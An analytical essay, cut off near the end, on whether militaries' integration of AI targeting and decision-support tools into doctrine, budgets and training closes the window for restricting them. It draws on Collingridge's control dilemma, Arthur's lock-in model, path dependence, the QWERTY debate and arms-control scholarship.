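# How quickly adoption into doctrine and infrastructure closes the window for restricting AI capabilities

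## What it means for the window to close

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from sorting intelligence to proposing targets. Many people who work on governing these systems think a dangerous capability is easy to restrict before armed forces depend on it and nearly impossible to restrict afterwards. They use "restriction" to mean a ban or binding limit on developing, holding or using the capability, set by treaty, law or national policy. The "window" is the period in which the states or voters who matter would still accept a restriction.

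Garcia (2026) argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that the window for governing military AI is closing because armed forces are building the technology into their institutions, which makes reversal difficult. Garcia gives no date for the closing and no measure of it, but several countries already use decision-support systems on the battlefield. These systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions for a human to approve. They learn from data and can produce unpredictable outputs in situations their training did not cover, and their speed leaves commanders less time to catch a mistake in a crisis. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, leave even less time. The rules so far are mostly voluntary. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but none faces a penalty for ignoring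 it.

If the window is closing, diplomats should probably accept a weak agreement now rather than wait five years for a strong one. If it is not, they would do better to wait until they know which uses do the most harm, because hurrying would only produce a poorly targeted rule.

People who say that time is short give different reasons. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026) reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that governments are running out of time because the technology is outpacing international law. Garcia's reason is dependence on the technology. How quickly software improves does not determine how much an army relies on it, and an army can rely heavily on software that stopped improving years ago. The argument about a closing window concerns dependence, which grows as a capability is built into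 doctrine, budgets, training, networks and daily work, a process usually called integration.

### The dilemma of control

The reasoning goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Collingridge argued that a society can avoid a technology's harms only if it knows what they are and can still change the technology, and that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody can tell what needs changing. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". People who invoke the dilemma often miss that this is a weaker claim than saying control has become impossible.

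*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design or use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge was writing, the damage was obvious, but change had become hard because other technologies had developed around the car and would have had to change with it.

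Genus and Stirling draw further obstacles from Collingridge's work. Competition between firms or states narrows the options because rivals concentrate on perfecting the same technology and stop looking at alternatives. Experts and organisations with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism. Large systems with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure also respond slowly to correction. A large weapons programme usually presents all of these obstacles.

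Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and instead advised favouring decisions that are quick and cheap to correct and keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that this advice requires the knowledge Collingridge says is missing, because a developer cannot estimate what flexibility costs or how much to build in early on, when it is worth most. Croy also doubts that people are ever so ignorant of a technology's effects. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908, because they had lived with cars for most of a century. The same seems true of military AI. Armies know a fair amount about how targeting goes wrong, so a government can partly anticipate the dangers of faster, automated targeting before a disaster happens.

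The dilemma in its bluntest form is more pessimistic than the historical record warrants. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often did gain control late. For example, they started cutting car emissions only after millions of polluting cars were on the road. Delay even helped them, because the case for control got stronger as the harm grew, and engineers made the remedies cheaper. Regulators of nuclear power and airliners knew little about rare catastrophic accidents, but they had strong means of control to compensate, because technically competent organisations ran the systems and almost nobody opposed strict safety.

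I would be much less confident in applying this to weapons, for two reasons. No authority can compel the major military powers the way a legislature can compel a carmaker. Regulators also removed only part of the harm and let motorists keep their cars, which is a smaller demand than asking an army to give up something it fights with. The same essay also lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that a rule aimed at the name tends to cover the wrong activities, or to miss its target once developers make small changes.

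### One tool, five stages

This section follows one hypothetical system, a tool that scans drone video and proposes targets to an artillery headquarters, where analysts have so far found them by eye.

Adoption begins with a demonstration, in which a company runs the tool on recorded footage for officers. If the tool is restricted at this point, the company loses the money it spent on development, but the army loses nothing it already has. A restriction would also be hard to argue for, since the tool has never been used in a war and has no record of mistakes.

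In the trial, one brigade uses the tool on exercises while analysts continue to work alongside it. A ban at this stage would end a small contract, and the brigade would carry on as before. The trial has produced some evidence about the tool's errors, though exercises are a poor guide to combat. A few officers also want to keep the tool.

Then the tool gets a budget line. A funded programme brings multi-year contracts, a project office, and legislators with jobs to protect in their districts, all of which make a restriction harder to pass. A programme can also create its own demand. Genus and Stirling relay Collingridge's account of a "hedging circle" in energy supply, in which planners expanded supply to meet generous forecasts of demand, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the forecasts came true. Similarly, the army could buy more drones because the tool can handle the video,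 then buy more copies of the tool to handle the additional video. Fielding, the issue of the tool to units for real use, normally happens around this stage.

The army then adapts its training and its doctrine, the official written guidance on how it fights. Once it has written its manuals on the assumption that a headquarters will have its targets within minutes, it sites its guns, stocks its shells and teaches its young officers accordingly. The switching cost, meaning the money, time and performance the army would lose by giving up the tool, now includes rewriting manuals and retraining staff. For some months the army would fight worse than it did the year before, and perhaps worse than its neighbour.

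Finally, the older method disappears as the analysts who could do the job by eye retire and the course that trained them closes. The army would then have to rebuild that skill before it could obey a ban. This is full lock-in, because past adoption has made changing course much harder than it was at the start.

Real systems do not keep to this order. An army at war may field a tool straight from a demonstration and write the doctrine later, if at all, so the date of fielding only roughly indicates how much the army depends on it. Knowledge of a tool's effects, the other half of the dilemma, also grows less reliably in military use than in civilian use. Drivers could see the smog, but states keep their AI capabilities secret, as Garcia points out. Outsiders may therefore know almost as little about the tool's mistakes at the end of the process as they did at the demonstration, even though restricting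 it has become steadily harder.

### Costly, unobtainable, impossible

Once the older method is gone, people tend to call the tool irreversible, a word that covers three different situations. A restriction is burdensome when a government could adopt it but would lose money, time or performance. It is politically unobtainable when governments or voters whose consent is required will not give it. It is physically impossible when nobody could carry it out, even if everyone wanted to.

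Cost alone does not determine whether a restriction can be adopted. A ban on a tool still in trials would cost almost nothing, but a single state with veto power could block it. Governments may still accept a very expensive restriction if they fear the weapon more than the expense.

The veto exists in the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the CCW as a framework treaty with five protocols that set rules for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and in November 2026 opposition from the United States, Russia and other powers kept a review conference from authorising treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

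Restricting a weapon becomes physically impossible less often than the rhetoric suggests. In a report on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, held that leaders could generally prevent the development of a major weapon at any stage if they were strong enough and willing enough to overcome pressure at home. It counted these missiles among the exceptions, because they were so bound up with the wider arms race that controlling them might mean slowing the whole race. Even in that exception, the obstacle is political. But SIPRI was writing about weapons in development, and restricting a weapon is harder once an army has reorganised itself around it.

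Where physical limits apply, they often depend on the deadline. The artillery headquarters cannot go back to trained analysts tomorrow, however much it spends, but it can if it has three years and a training budget. Know-how is different because no government can make engineers forget how to build the tool, but a ban on using the tool does not require that.

The window closes when restrictions can no longer win political consent. Most arguments that it is closing start from the cost of restriction and assume that consent falls as cost rises. That assumption may well be right, but it needs its own evidence.

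### Changing the supplier and giving up the capability

When an army removes a system, supplier replacement can be confused with relinquishment. Supplier replacement means swapping one vendor's system for another while keeping the capability, whereas relinquishment means giving up the capability itself, whoever supplies it. If the defence ministry falls out with the company behind the imagined targeting tool and buys a competitor's version, the company loses a customer, but the headquarters still gets its targets from a machine. Advocates of restriction have gained nothing from the change.

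Giving up the capability becomes harder as the army adopts it, while replacing one vendor's tool with another's becomes easier. During the trial, the army can give up the tool in a day because the analysts are still at their desks, whereas a replacement might take months to buy and test. Once the older method has gone, another vendor's tool can fit into the same manuals and headquarters, but doing without any such tool means rebuilding the headquarters. A quick change of vendor at that point therefore doesn't show that the army could manage without the capability. It may suggest the opposite if the government rushed the replacement because it could not tolerate a gap.

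This also limits the usefulness of Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options open. Having options helps a buyer leave a bad supplier, but it does little for anyone who wants to eliminate the capability. If three vendors are competing for the contract, three companies have a reason to lobby against a ban.

### Three views of timing

On one view, adoption itself closes the window. Each new contract, each new manual and each analyst who retires narrows later choices, a process social scientists call path dependence. A rival view holds that military usefulness matters more. States keep weapons that win battles and give up those that don't, and it matters little whether negotiations start before or after a weapon is fielded. Others argue that early rules, agreed before a weapon is widely used in war, are useful even when broken because they can still shape what follows.

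Much of this disagreement is about facts. If adoption closes the window, most restrictions on weapons already in service should have failed. If a weapon's usefulness determines whether it can be restricted, armies should have given up the less useful weapons whether or not they had fielded them. How fast the window closes also matters, because thirty years leaves room for a kind of diplomacy that three years does not. So does whether a government can undo integration by giving up the capability, not just by changing vendors.

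It is also unclear whether anyone can measure any of this in advance. Croy's complaint against Collingridge applies here: the cost of a later correction is hardest to estimate in a technology's early days, when a government deciding whether to act most needs the estimate.

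## The view that adoption itself closes the window

Garcia's warning, which appeared in a risk report from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies threats to humanity, covers only a few of the steps by which integration makes reversal difficult. Commanders who are short of time may rely on a machine's recommendation where they would once have waited for a full analysis, and an army that speeds up pushes its adversaries to build similar systems to keep up. Economists and historians worked out a fuller account of this process decades ago, mostly from the history of typewriters, cars and power stations.

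On this view, a weapon is harder to restrict after adoption than before, even if it has become no more useful. If an army has trained and equipped itself around one weapon while an equally useful one is still in trials, the weapon in service should be much harder to restrict.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known version of this view in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The working paper starts with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Once slightly more drivers happen to keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so more drivers do it, and eventually everyone does. Nobody could have predicted the side from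 the drivers' preferences, and it may not be the better one. Small payments to individual drivers probably wouldn't get them to switch.

In the model, the sides of the road become two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, each when an old machine wears out. They can't wait, and they keep whatever they choose. If neither technology had any users, half the buyers would prefer A and half would prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because makers learn from its use and improve the next version. Economists call this increasing returns.

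Consider a buyer who prefers B. Let a be what A would be worth to this buyer with no other users, and b what B would be worth, so that b is larger than a. Each existing user of a technology adds s to its value. If A has nA users and B has nB, the buyer gives up the preference for B and takes A when

a + s·nA > b + s·nB

which rearranges to

nA − nB > (b − a)/s

The left-hand side is A's lead in users. The right-hand side is the strength of the buyer's preference for B divided by the gain per extra user. Once A's lead exceeds that threshold, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so every later sale lengthens A's lead and B never recovers. B has its own threshold, beyond which buyers who prefer A choose B.

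Suppose the preference for B is worth 6 and each extra user adds 0.5. The threshold is then a lead of 6/0.5, or 12 adopters. At exactly 12, the technologies are tied for this buyer, who might choose either. At 13, A is ahead by half a point and has won.

An online exposition, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, treats A's lead as a random walk between two barriers, known as the gambler's ruin problem, which makes it possible to calculate how long lock-in takes. If the buyers who prefer A also do so by 6 points, and tied buyers toss a coin, one technology shuts out the other after an average of 153 purchases. Converting that to years requires an adoption rate. Lock-in would take about three years at fifty purchases a year, and about thirty at five. A already has a 74% chance of winning when it is only six users ahead, well before it reaches the threshold.

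Doubling the gain per user to 1 halves the threshold to 6 and cuts the average wait by almost three-quarters, to 41 purchases. Pooled data or a common network could therefore shorten the window a lot, because they make each adoption more valuable to the next buyer.

Once A has won, reversal gets steadily more expensive. When A leads by 13, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would bring the next buyer who prefers B back to B, but when A leads by 100, it would take more than 44. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot rescue the excluded technology, but that large ones can drive out the dominant one. In arms control, a ban is more like a large subsidy. If the model applies, voluntary principles should have little effect once armies depend on a tool, but a binding rule could still work if somebody can enforce it.

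The result depends on returns continuing to increase. With constant or diminishing returns, the market in Arthur's model splits evenly in the long run, whatever happened early on. Even technologies that improve with use can end up sharing a market if the improvements stop.

The model also fits restriction imperfectly. Arthur was describing competition between two new technologies, whereas an army considering a targeting tool is comparing it with the method it already uses. The old method starts with all the users, so lock-in at first works against the tool. Overcoming that may take a war or a very large advantage, and lock-in protects the tool only afterwards.

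### Politics and large systems

The political scientist Paul Pierson thinks the process is at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to reverse there. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses "path dependence" narrowly, to mean that each step in one direction makes another more likely because leaving keeps getting harder. Pierson takes four causes from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations that come true because people act on them.

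Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw moves one colour's share from 50% to 67%. If the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a draw moves the share only to about 50.5%, so the early draws largely settle the outcome. But unlike Arthur's market, the urn never crosses a threshold. If military adoption works like the urn, the image of a closing window is slightly misleading, because the chances of a restriction would shrink gradually, with no date after which it was too late.

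Several features of politics strengthen the effect. People can rarely get a political result alone, so they tend to stick with whatever they expect others to support. Those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Bad policies can survive for years because it is hard to tell how well a policy is working. The usual correctives are also weaker. Most government departments, unlike firms, have no rivals to lose customers to when they are badly run. Politicians have short time horizons, and the designers of political institutions often deliberately make existing arrangements hard to change.

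Pierson concedes in a footnote that international relations, unlike most of politics, has something resembling natural selection, and an army that keeps a bad system may lose a war to a rival. But that pressure is weak in a long peace, and it selects only for military performance, so it would not remove a system that wins battles but kills too many civilians.

The historian Thomas Hughes reached similar conclusions from the growth of electric power. Hughes counted far more than machinery as part of a power system. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, mentions banks and factories along with the power companies. He called such systems' tendency to keep going "technological momentum". Study notes on Fandom, a wiki host, reproduce his statement that mature systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum",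 and that much of their mass comes from organisations and people with an interest in them. By this reasoning, a targeting system's momentum would come more from the contractors, trainers and staff officers around it than from the software.

Hughes did not think technological change was beyond human control. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with him in American Heritage, recounts how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. The councils acted while the industry was young, which fits the idea of a window, and they had very little power compared with a modern state, but they only delayed electricity. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes concluded that anyone who wants to direct technological change has to master its politics and economics as well as its engineering.

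In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) extended the argument to whole economies, claiming that fossil fuels persist because engines, roads and power stations grew up together with the companies, regulators and subsidies that support them. Unruh calls this combination a techno-institutional complex. Cost alone does not seem to explain its survival. In 1980 a study by the British Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy intensity by 20%. After people had made those savings, another study in 1990 found a further 20%. Economists usually reply that such savings must have hidden costs, or firms would already have made them.

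Unruh also thinks increasing returns are strongest while a technology is still spreading and fade as its market fills up. If so, the window closes mostly during that early spread, possibly before outsiders have noticed much dependence. The contest between rival technologies can also be short; direct and alternating current competed intensely for only five years, from 1887 to 1892. During that time Thomas Edison, who backed direct current, tried to make alternating current look dangerous by patenting an electric chair and persuading New York State to use it for executions. Alternating current won anyway and eventually absorbed the direct current network.

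Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and argues in a follow-up article (Unruh 2002) that escaping it may take pressure from outside the system. For military AI, that pressure might come from a disaster that frightens several governments at once, but no one can plan a negotiation around such an event.

### What ties an army to a tool

Plummer (2025), in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, makes this argument about the US military. Plummer, a former senior defence official who now works for an advocacy group, predicted that the defence bill then before Congress would set the direction of military AI policy for the next quarter-century, but gave no data for that figure. There is little evidence on how armies come to depend on AI, and the case for most of the mechanisms below rests on reasoning about incentives.

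Follow-on contracts favor the company that built the prototype, which already has the data, the security clearances and the engineers who know the system. A competitor has to spend heavily to catch up. US law adds to this advantage by letting the Pentagon award the production contract without another competition if it chose the prototype's maker competitively and the project succeeded. This ties the army to the vendor more than to the capability. Plummer worries about reliance on a few AI developers whose incentives differ from the government's, but notes that building the systems in-house would be slower because the Pentagon lacks the talent, infrastructure and money.

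Doctrine and training make the capability harder for the army to give up. Plummer quotes the air force strategist John Boyd: "what is doctrine on day one becomes dogma forever after". Units that fight together need the same procedures, so a brigade that disliked the targeting tool could not go back to the old manual on its own. Early definitions can also become hard to change. Everyone in Washington wants "trustworthy" AI, but Plummer points out that engineers would take this to mean secure and well-tested software, operators would want something soldiers are willing to use, and lawyers would emphasise explainability and human control. If the engineers' definition prevails, the army could buy ten years' worth of systems that keep no useful record of who approved what. A later treaty requiring human approval would then be much harder to verify, even if every government still supported it.

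Adoption also gives people a career interest in keeping the system. A programme office hires people for their knowledge of it, and their promotions depend on its growth. Some of them eventually become the senior officers whom ministers consult about restricting it. The only comparable group with careers that depend on the army doing without the system is the analysts it replaced, and most of them have left. Plummer expects the choice between using AI to improve existing forces and redesigning the forces around it to shape recruitment and retention for decades.

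The loss of skills that a tool replaces is probably the hardest effect of adoption to reverse, and it can begin long before anyone retires. An analyst who spends the day approving a machine's suggestions gets less practice at finding targets in raw video, and may still look fully qualified on paper. Garcia raises the broader worry that human judgement will erode as machine learning takes over roles people used to fill. An army could slow this loss fairly cheaply by making some units practise regularly without the tool. Generals may accept this more readily than any other way of keeping a restriction possible, because units need that practice anyway in case an enemy jams or hacks the tool.

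Shared networks spread the dependence to people who never chose the tool. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a civilian equivalent in which a railway gets more value from a track gauge when more of the railways it connects to use the same one. Once gun crews, drone operators and allied headquarters all rely on the format in which the targeting tool sends coordinates, removing the tool disrupts their work too. A government that wants to give up the tool may then have to negotiate with its allies before negotiating with its enemies. In Arthur's terms, the network raises the gain per user, which shortens the window more than any other change.

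Rivals' adoption of the tool makes it more dangerous to be the only army without it, whereas the other mechanisms make the tool more expensive to remove. Secrecy increases this danger, because governments that cannot see what their rivals have tend to assume the worst, as Garcia says. This is the one mechanism that a treaty could reverse directly. If all the rivals gave up the tool together and could check that the others had done so, the danger of being without it would largely disappear, although the analysts who had retired would still be gone.

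### The dispute over the keyboard

Critics of the idea of lock-in have focused on its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. The rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936 was supposedly fast enough for an employer to recover the cost of retraining a typist within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

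The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reported in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they had found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. A popular version of their argument, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the US Navy study behind the ten-day figure. In the study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours and sped up by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute, while eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and sped up by 28%.

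The comparison was badly flawed. For the Dvorak group, the Navy compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, and averaging the first four was enough to cut the measured gain by almost half. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen either group. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran a keyboard test for the US government, Dvorak himself ran the Navy experiment and owned the patent.

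The argument continued. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and simple search experiments to check several supposed myths about QWERTY's origins, and sided strongly with David and Arthur. But the Navy figures are no longer good evidence that typists are stuck with a much worse keyboard.

Advocates of restriction could reply that their case doesn't require the technology to be inferior, since a targeting tool might serve an army very well and still be terrible for civilians. That is fair, but QWERTY would still be weaker evidence for their view. If it is about as good as Dvorak, people may keep it simply because they have no reason to change, so its survival doesn't show that adoption alone can keep a technology in use. Armies may likewise have kept any given weapon because it works well enough.

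Liebowitz and Margolis broaden the criticism in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that past choices limit later ones, but argue that this often does no harm, as when a factory installs a power system and uses it for decades. Sometimes people regret a choice they couldn't have known was wrong, which is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns ignorance. They count lock-in as a real failure only when somebody knew of a better option, could have had it at an acceptable cost, and didn't take it.

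Liebowitz and Margolis think this is rare because anyone who spots the mistake can make money by correcting it. In an example of Arthur's, the first buyer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, though B would be better if enough people adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine A and B as two towns, each with a single landowner. If a hundred firms will eventually settle, B's owner can afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, and A's owner only 1,450. B should therefore attract the firms, even though it initially offers less.

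The history of video recorders supports their view. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The electronics company RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax, mainly because their tapes recorded for longer. Customers preferred VHS, and Betamax's big early lead did not protect it, even in a market with strong network effects.

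A defender of Arthur can answer that Betamax's lead never reached the threshold. That may be right, but nobody had measured the threshold beforehand, and the same answer could explain away any reversal. Claims about military AI have the same weakness. If a government gave up a tool whose adoption everyone had called irreversible, believers in lock-in could say that the window had still been open.

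But the argument about profit applies poorly to weapons. A landowner can collect rent from a successful town, and a patent holder can collect royalties. If a ban on a targeting tool made every country safer, no company could charge for that safety, so nobody would have a commercial reason to pay the early costs of securing the ban. Pierson makes the same objection about political institutions in general, since private investors cannot patent them or capture the long-term gains from building them.

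### Why ignoring sunk costs does not help

Economists also object that a rational government should ignore money it has already spent, since it can't get that money back, and compare only future costs and benefits. If armies keep a tool because they paid so much for it, they are making an elementary mistake, and someone could in principle talk them out of it.

Lock-in doesn't depend on that mistake, though some officials surely make it. Suppose the army can buy the targeting tool for $900 million and run it for $40 million a year. The army values the extra speed at $100 million a year, and the human analysts cost $60 million a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the tool has a net cost of $300 million ($900 million to buy and $400 million to run, less $1 billion in benefits), while the analysts cost $600 million. A ban before the purchase would therefore cost the army $300 million.

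Now suppose the ban comes just after the purchase, when the analysts have left and rebuilding the skill would cost $200 million. The $900 million is sunk, so a rational planner leaves it out, which makes the tool look much cheaper to keep. Over the next ten years, keeping the tool has a net benefit of $600 million, while going back to analysts has a net cost of $800 million. The ban therefore costs $1.4 billion, almost five times as much as before, even though nobody has made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis describe the same behaviour in firms, which rationally keep old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new.

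The effect fades as the equipment ages. After ten years the army has to buy a new tool, so the $900 million is a future cost again and a ban would cost $500 million. An army that rents its software at the equivalent yearly price is always in that position. Software may therefore commit an army less than ships or missiles do, at least financially. After a ban, the army would still have to spend $200 million rebuilding the skill, and it might perform worse while it rewrote its doctrine. How a government pays for military AI could affect the length of the window almost as much as the speed of adoption does.

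Organised interests such as the contractor, the programme office and the local legislator also care about next year's money, not sunk costs. Each knows it stands to lose a lot from a ban, while the gains are spread across a public that may never hear of the tool, or go to foreign civilians who have no vote. A restriction costs the army least when a contract is up for renewal, but that is also when those who benefit from the programme have the most reason to fight for it.

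## The view that military usefulness decides, whatever the timing

Some scholars of arms control accept that switching costs rise with adoption but doubt that these costs usually defeat a restriction. Armies test weapons, field the ones that work and write their doctrine around the best of them, so a weapon central to an army's doctrine is probably one that wins battles. Governments refuse to give it up for that reason, and would have refused ten years earlier if they had known how good it was.

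*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) quotes an early version of this argument, made by M.W. Royse in 1928. Royse observed that the Hague peace conference kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes as legitimate weapons but condemned expanding bullets, which he considered inefficient, and free balloons, which he considered perfectly useless. He concluded that the rules of war restrict a weapon more or less in inverse proportion to its effectiveness.

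Sceptics often cite the crossbow. A church council under Pope Innocent II banned its use against Christians in 1139, but armies all over Europe were using it within a few decades, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, applies the same reasoning to current diplomacy, deriding proposals that assume hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Even critics of this outlook think it describes how governments behave. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, traces it to realism, a theory of international politics centred on power, and thinks it helps explain why China, Russia and the United States all oppose a ban on autonomous weapons.

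If this view is right, campaigners gain little by acting early, whether the weapon they want to ban is very useful or useless.

### Watts's criteria and Crootof's factors

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and identified six traits that affect whether states will accept limits.

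Watts thinks effectiveness probably matters most in whether a weapon can be restricted. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies who were previously safe, or because it can win a war outright. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons reach soldiers inside fortifications, and long campaigns against these weapons have produced only limits on their use near civilians. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of weapons that can win a war, and states have refused any specific limit on their use under the law of war.

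A weapon's novelty is a much weaker predictor than its military usefulness of whether states will accept restrictions on it. States accepted early restrictions on bombing from the air and on chemical and biological weapons, but resisted early restrictions on submarines and nuclear weapons.

Deployment is the criterion closest to the idea of a closing window. Watts uses the term to mean how far states have acquired a weapon, fielded it and integrated it into their operations. States have been somewhat willing to restrict weapons they had not yet deployed. Widely deployed weapons are "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof", and states sometimes accept limits on using such a weapon while refusing to ban it. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and took decades to produce bans.

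Weapons are medically compatible if field hospitals can treat the wounds they cause, and such weapons tend to escape regulation. By contrast, states readily banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Powerful states often try to ban disruptive weapons that threaten their position, as Britain did with submarines, but they almost never succeed. Notorious weapons are easier to restrict, and a patient campaign can make even an effective, widely deployed weapon notorious.

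Crootof asked a narrower question, about outright bans, and counted a ban as successful only if states enacted it and used the weapon less. She found eight factors that seem to help a ban succeed and applied them to autonomous weapons.

| Factor | What it predicts | Crootof's verdict on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering | Little by itself, because campaigners allege it of nearly every weapon | Neutral: a robot sentry's bullet does the same damage as a human sentry's |
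| Inherently indiscriminate effects | Some help, though states dispute which weapons qualify | Neutral: armies can use these weapons discriminately |
| Ineffectiveness | A ban is much easier; most failed bans covered very effective weapons | Against a ban |
| Other means to the same end | States give up a weapon more readily if another can do its job | Against: some tasks need faster reactions than a human has |
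| A clear, narrow ban | States know what they are giving up and can spot violations | Against: outsiders cannot see how autonomous a weapon is |
| Earlier regulation | A related rule helps, unless new technology has made the weapon more useful | Neutral: no directly relevant rule exists |
| Public concern and campaigning | Some help, but far from decisive | In favour |
| Commitment by states | The best single indicator, especially among states that make or use the weapon | Against: only a few states had called for a ban |

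Crootof argued that autonomous weapons were already in service. Her definition covers missiles that select their own targets after launch, sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo, and the Aegis air-defence system on warships. Aegis may have contributed to a US cruiser shooting down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, yet the United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Norway and Spain still used it when Crootof wrote. This is good evidence for the usefulness view, since navies kept a system they valued even after a notorious disaster.

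But Crootof also wrote that "the window of opportunity is closing" and urged states to regulate autonomous weapons immediately, before the habits of the first users shaped international law. She thought regulation much more achievable than a ban. Later that year, Crootof (2015) merged her factors with Watts's in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. According to the combined list, a ban is more likely to succeed if no state has yet integrated the weapon into its forces. So both of the scholars who did most to set out the usefulness view think timing matters.

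### Desirable and feasible restrictions

Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and reduced them to two questions: whether states want a restriction and whether they could make it work.

A restriction is desirable when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians indiscriminately, or threatens political or military stability. Each government also has to weigh how much it wants to keep the weapon against how much it wants its enemies not to have it.

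Feasibility depends on how many states have to take part and whether they can agree on a clear line, keep to it, and check that others do too. Keeping to a rule can be hard even for a state that tries. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the law that required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany initially tried to comply in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

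Scharre and Lamberth illustrate desirability by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, kill more civilians and do lasting damage to the environment. If states banned the most horrific weapons first, they would have started with nuclear weapons. Instead, most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals because nuclear weapons give a decisive advantage that no other weapon offers.

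Chemical weapons do have some military value, however. The threat of gas alone forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most governments have decided that this advantage doesn't justify the suffering, or the risk that the enemy will use gas in return. The comparison therefore supports a moderate version of the usefulness view: states may give up a weapon of some value, but not one they consider indispensable.

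Fear of retaliation also explains why states can leave a useful weapon unused for years. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. A government that does not fear retaliation is much less restrained, as when Syria's Bashar al-Assad used gas on his own people. This explanation does not depend on how far an army has adopted a weapon.

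Watts found that states accept limits on using a widely deployed weapon more readily than a ban. Scharre and Lamberth found that limits on use tend to collapse in wartime, and that complete bans hold better because everyone can see where the line is. Both findings can be true, because Watts was mostly explaining which rules states will sign, while Scharre and Lamberth were mostly explaining which rules they will obey. Together, the findings are discouraging for military AI, because once armies rely on a tool, they are most likely to accept limits on its use, which are also the rules they are most likely to break.

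### What inspectors see

Military usefulness does not explain why rivals fail to limit weapons when a deal would save both of them money. To explain this, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections thorough enough to prove compliance because those inspections would also expose their weaknesses. Without such inspections, each side still fears that the other will cheat, which is the usual explanation for why deals fail.

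In their model, one state decides whether to build a new weapon in secret while a rival watches. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the state will keep to a deal if

(p + m(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, because the state forfeits the deal if the rival detects the programme or if the programme succeeds and the weapon becomes known. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

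Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If p is 0.2, the expected profit from cheating is 5, and the rival needs at least a 38% chance of detecting the programme to deter it. If a faster technology raises p to 0.3, the expected profit rises to 8 and the rival needs at least a 71% chance of detection.

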